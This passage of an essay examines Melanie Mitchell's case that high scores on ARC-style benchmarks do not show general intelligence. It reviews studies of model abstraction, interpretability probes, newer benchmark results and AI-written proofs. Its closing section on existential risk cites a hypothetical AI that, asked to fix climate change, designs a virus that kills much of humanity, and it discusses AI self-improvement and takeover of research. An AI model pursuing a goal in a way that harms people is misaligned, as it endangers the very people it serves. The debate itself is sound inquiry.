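The low agreement is largely to be expected, however, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The frequency of wrong answers is more informative. According to the counts in the paper, models that had written a correct program misjudged about 7% of the pairs in classification, and failed at about 10% of the inversions and 16% of the attempts to invent a new pair. So the models did contradict their own programs, but in a minority of answers. They also could not consult those programs, because each session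 was fresh.

Ambiguous puzzles are another difficulty. In one, each row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey cell, whose position decides the colour of the whole row. The examples would also fit a broader rule that divides wider grids into three regions and colours each row according to the region its grey cell is in. PotARCin uses the narrower rule because a solver would have little reason to infer the broader one. The choice matters a great deal, because the models' programs succeeded only about 3% of the time on a collection of broader versions. A pair that PotARCin treats as breaking the rule may follow another rule that fits the examples equally well, so some apparent failures may be reasonable disagreements, as with letter-string problems that have several defensible answers.

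The public puzzles probably give the models an advantage, since some or all of the models may have trained on them. The team therefore wrote 50 new ones. Output accuracy on these ranged from 17% to 64%, and the models completed all five tasks only 1–8% of the time. They had particular trouble with wrong grids made by people, accepting 47–71% of them as correct. With so few puzzles, the scores are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the best result, Claude's 8%, runs from 4% to 15%.

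No formal human comparison exists for these puzzles. Usually two or three team members tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them drew the right output grid. This shows that people can solve the puzzles by drawing the output, but not how often they would succeed at all five tasks. Many people could not write the Python program. Without a human score, the 8% figure does not show how far a model is from human understanding. PotARCin also leaves out conceptual slippage, which was central to Copycat, because its new examples stay close to the original ones.

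### Evidence for stable abstractions

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) gives a more favourable picture of what models represent. The team wrote a program that generates puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts. The project grew out of Mondorf's research visit to New York University and Princeton. Beger and Yi are co-authors, but Mitchell is not.

The team produced 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked them by hand. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model they tested, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It scored 83% on the concept "center" but only 36% on "same and different" and 33% on "count".

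Some of the drop from 63.5% to 23% is again expected, because the lower figure counts only puzzles for which the model solved all ten grids. If success on each grid were independent and every puzzle equally hard, the model would solve all ten about 1% of the time. Its higher score suggests that it had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for others. The study did not test people on the new puzzles.

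Mondorf and colleagues then examined the numbers the models computed internally while reading the examples, to test whether two puzzles that share a property have more similar internal representations than two that don't. A score of 50% would be chance. In Qwen3.5-27B, the score reached 73.4% for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and was 64.5% in the same layer of the network for puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the score for operations fell only slightly, to 71.6%.

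They read this as evidence that models form stable abstractions of operations across many different puzzles. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only match surface patterns. But it doesn't conflict with the results from Mitchell's group, because a model could have a general representation of recolouring and still choose which objects to recolour by an accidental feature, such as the order of the digits. The evidence is also correlational, as the authors acknowledge, because they did not alter the representations to see whether the model's answers changed.

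### Where the newest models stand

The leading models now score close to the maximum on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small video-game-like environments in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder reported at the benchmark's launch that every leading model scored below 1%. The table gives percentage scores as of 20 November 2026 from *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks.

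| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |

These models are newer than any that Mitchell's group tested for use of the intended rules or on PotARCin, so the error rates in those studies may not apply to them. The new scores also don't show which rules the models use.

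Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an alternative. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the alternative preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Letting a model remember its earlier reasoning seems reasonable in a test of exploration, since human players remember theirs.

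Smaller systems have also improved. In the annual ARC Prize competition, the best private score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03% in 2025, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition and the winner reached 91.25%, all with open-source programs that run offline.

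## What Mitchell concludes about general intelligence

Mitchell uses results like these to argue that a high test score does not show that AI has reached general intelligence. She has made the case over several years, in essays and interviews. Put together, it has four steps:

1. General intelligence requires abstractions that carry over to new situations.
2. A test score is evidence of general intelligence only if the solver reached it through such abstractions.
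3. Experiments show that models often reach their scores in other ways.
4. High scores therefore don't establish general intelligence by themselves.

The argument leaves open whether a machine could be generally intelligent. Headlines can make Mitchell sound more alarmed than she is. The Yale Review chose the subtitle of her 2026 essay *Jagged Intelligence*, "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs". She had suggested "The Nature of AI's Intelligence", as she explains in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*.

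### Abstractions that carry over

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. One is to treat success on a narrow task as a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She found that deep-learning systems, unlike people, often could not transfer what they learned to other contexts, because they had not learned the abstract concepts needed to do so.

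In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell said that dealing with novelty takes a model of the world or a collection of them, and that analogy is "very much part of that". She doesn't think large language models have this capacity yet. But she also said that people aren't very general either, and that their generality comes more from their social surroundings than from their individual minds.

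Recent AI work in mathematics seriously challenges the idea that general ability needs humanlike concepts. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists for doing it.

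Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It states that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, which has a formula much like the determinant's. The proofs of both conjectures come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

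Shortcuts don't easily explain these results. A model can pick the right multiple-choice answer for a bad reason, but a proof has to include its reasoning, and Lean checks every step. The models also could not have memorised proofs that nobody had written. They must have some ability to generalise beyond their training examples, at least in mathematics, though the proofs don't show whether it resembles human abstraction.

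In July 2026, Mitchell discussed AI and mathematics with the mathematician Steven Strogatz for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI model had recently combined two areas of mathematics in a new way to solve a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Mitchell called such a combination creative. It also reminded her of a program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and needed a person to pick out the interesting ones. She wondered how many wrong paths the new model had tried and how it identified the right one.

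She also asked whether success in pure mathematics would spread to other fields or stay confined, as the chess computer Deep Blue's success did after it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. She pointed out that other sciences have many loosely formulated questions and nothing like a proof to aim for, which is a good reason not to extrapolate too quickly. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Mitchell herself describes today's language models as "trained on everything".

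Her group replies more directly to the objection about humanlike concepts. Beger and colleagues accept that nonhuman reasoning is sometimes desirable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But they argue that models will need to grasp human abstractions to generalise and explain their reasoning in ways people can understand. This is convincing for explanation, since people who work with a model need to anticipate what it will do, but less so for generalisation. o3's grids were wrong more often when it stated an unintended rule, but the designers had built the puzzles around human concepts, so those concepts were the most likely to work. In mathematics or biology, other concepts might generalise just as well. The first step is more convincing if it requires abstractions that transfer, whether or not people share them.

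### What a score is evidence of

Another fallacy in the 2021 essay is the "wishful mnemonic", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for naming part of a program after an ability one hopes it has, such as "UNDERSTAND". Mitchell applies the term to benchmarks with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When machines outscored people on such tests, headlines announced that computers understood language better than humans. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* quotes her reply that outscoring people on a test named after an ability is different from having more of that ability than they do.

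Her Yale Review essay describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in its training photographs of malignant lesions. In the conversation with Quanta Magazine, she described a system that could answer questions about scientific diagrams even when the experimenters withheld the diagrams.

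But people take shortcuts too, and a fair comparison should give people and models the same material. In the ConceptARC comparison, people saw colours and the models received digits. Mitchell points out that identical material can also be unfair. A bar exam assumes that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet, so the same questions may measure different things in a lawyer and a language model. The best remedy is to vary the conditions for both, as Lewis and Mitchell did with altered alphabets. For ConceptARC, that would include giving people the digits.

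The second step is also too strict because it requires a particular method. If a model's strange rule kept working on new puzzles of every kind, it would be odd to deny that the model had the ability. The ruler is a bad basis for diagnosis because it stops working when the photographs change. A score is therefore better evidence of general ability if it stays high after changes that leave the underlying problem the same, and one can test this without knowing how the solver works.

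*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), by Mitchell and her Santa Fe Institute colleague David Krakauer, contrasts mental models that rely on statistical correlations with those that rely on causal mechanisms. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), a paper that proposes its own framework, their survey doesn't define understanding. The survey concludes that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", and that a machine's understanding may differ from a person's.

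In 2026 Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she wasn't sure there was any single notion of real understanding. A chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail oddly when asked about it, so it understands the story along one dimension but not another. She suggested that deep understanding might simply mean understanding along many dimensions. PotARCin applies this idea through its five uses of one rule.

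### Failures that may not last

The third step rests on experiments like those with altered alphabets and ConceptARC. The Yale Review essay adds others. In one arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the five kiwis doesn't affect the total, but researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made several models much less accurate. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones.

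These failures may not apply to the newest models, which score close to the maximum on the original ARC. Such limits can disappear quickly. In a 2021 essay, Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year.

Mitchell answers this objection in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. She says that people call researchers who report failures "AI deniers" and tell them their results aren't worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. She objects to using speculation about the future to reject studies of present systems. This is a sound defence of the studies, since a finding about GPT-4 remains true of GPT-4, but it doesn't support a general claim about today's AI. The Yale Review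 essay makes such a claim, that these unhumanlike failures "have not gone away", although its kiwi and programming examples come from older models. The altered riddles that misled Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 are better evidence for it.

A model can also fail for reasons other than a lack of abstraction. In *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) tested a small language model, LLaMA2-7b, on several sets of puzzles. Without further training it did badly, scoring 1% on ARC and about chance on a multiple-choice text version of RAVEN, a set of matrix puzzles.

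The researchers then trained only the input layer, which turns pieces of text into the numbers that the rest of the network processes. The model then solved RAVEN and another set almost perfectly but still did poorly on ARC. Yun and colleagues argue that it is too strict to expect an abstract reasoner to handle any input without adapting to it. A database program may accept data in only one format, but what it does with the data is still abstract.

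They also tested whether training on one kind of RAVEN puzzle helped the model with another. After this training, it needed only 80 examples of the new kind to do about as well as it otherwise did with 8,000. But training on puzzles with randomly shuffled answers helped nearly as much. Shuffled answers teach no logic, so most of the benefit came from familiarity with the symbols.

So poor performance without training doesn't prove that a model lacks useful abilities, because an unfamiliar format may hide them. But Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show humanlike abstraction. People can solve a new kind of puzzle after a few examples, which is the ability ARC tests.

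### Testing models like infants and animals

Psychologists have long had to study minds that cannot explain themselves, and Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow their methods. Her keynote sets out six principles:

- Watch for the human tendency to see human qualities in other things.
- Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and run control experiments.
- Vary the test items.
- Look for the mechanism behind a result.
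- Distinguish performance from competence.
- Study errors and publish negative results.

Her first example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was responding to small, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop tapping.

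The second example is a dispute about infants. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. The babies usually reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that they preferred helpful behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

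Controls of this kind would expose many shortcuts in AI models. But that dispute lasted 17 years, and a language model can become obsolete within a year, so researchers would need controls they can rerun on each new model, such as puzzles that a program generates. Mitchell also hopes for progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, which she compares to neuroscience.

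### From scores to general intelligence

Mitchell doubts that general intelligence is defined clearly enough for a score to establish that a system has it. In her *Science* essay "Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence" (2024), she notes that AI researchers narrowed the goal after finding chess much easier to automate than folding laundry, and that many now count only "cognitive tasks". She writes that most cognitive scientists would instead describe intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that no single scale can measure.

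She also argues that success on tasks is not the same as success in a job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI beats doctors on some benchmarks. This is good evidence against predicting employment from test scores, but weaker evidence about intelligence, because regulation and habit can also keep people in their jobs.

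Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a Nature commentary in which the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Mitchell's. They argue that, by reasonable standards and without a bias towards human ways of thinking, generally intelligent machines already exist. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Someone who defines general intelligence as wide-ranging competence can accept their conclusion and still agree with Mitchell that no single benchmark proves it.

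Mitchell has changed her mind on some points. She told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could produce today's systems. In 2021 she had told Strogatz that machines could not transfer their brilliance to other domains, a claim central to her argument at the time. When he asked in 2026 whether this was still true, she said she didn't know how to talk about transfer in a model trained on everything, especially in mathematics.

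Her view of the body's role in intelligence has shifted less clearly. In the 2021 essay, she called the idea that intelligence is all in the brain a fallacy. In March 2026 she told Riley that she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though having one makes learning more efficient. Three months later, in The Yale Review, she again listed embodiment among the most important differences between people and language models.

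Mitchell now stresses the limits of accuracy scores on ARC, and in her keynote she calls for more rigorous methods instead of ever harder benchmarks. Riley's introduction mentions an AI test that "we both used to like (and now have mixed feelings about)", but Riley doesn't name it.

### The dispute over existential risk

Mitchell drew on her view of intelligence at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, where she argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the motion. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it.

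In her 2024 essay, Mitchell objects to such fears. She cites Bengio's thought experiment of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus that kills much of humanity. Mitchell replies that greater intelligence gives people better insight into others' intentions and lets them adjust their actions. She also doubts that a machine could rapidly improve its own intelligence by rewriting its software, since people cannot easily re-engineer their brains.

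Supporters of the motion can answer that a capable system could understand people perfectly and still pursue harmful goals, just as a fraudster may understand a victim very well. Mitchell's argument has a gap here, because understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. She attributes human goals to innate needs and a social environment, and she says that language models have no desires of their own. If machines are so unlike people, what is true of people offers little reassurance about how machines would behave.

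By July 2026, Mitchell sounded less certain about AI self-improvement. She told Quanta Magazine that she would be worried if she were starting out today, and that she didn't know whether to expect AI to take over machine-learning research and improve itself.

She still objects to describing AI systems as sentient, devious or scheming, and she told Riley that politicians were making policy based on such language. When Riley asked whether she meant Geoffrey Hinton, she said that many people talk this way and did not name anyone.
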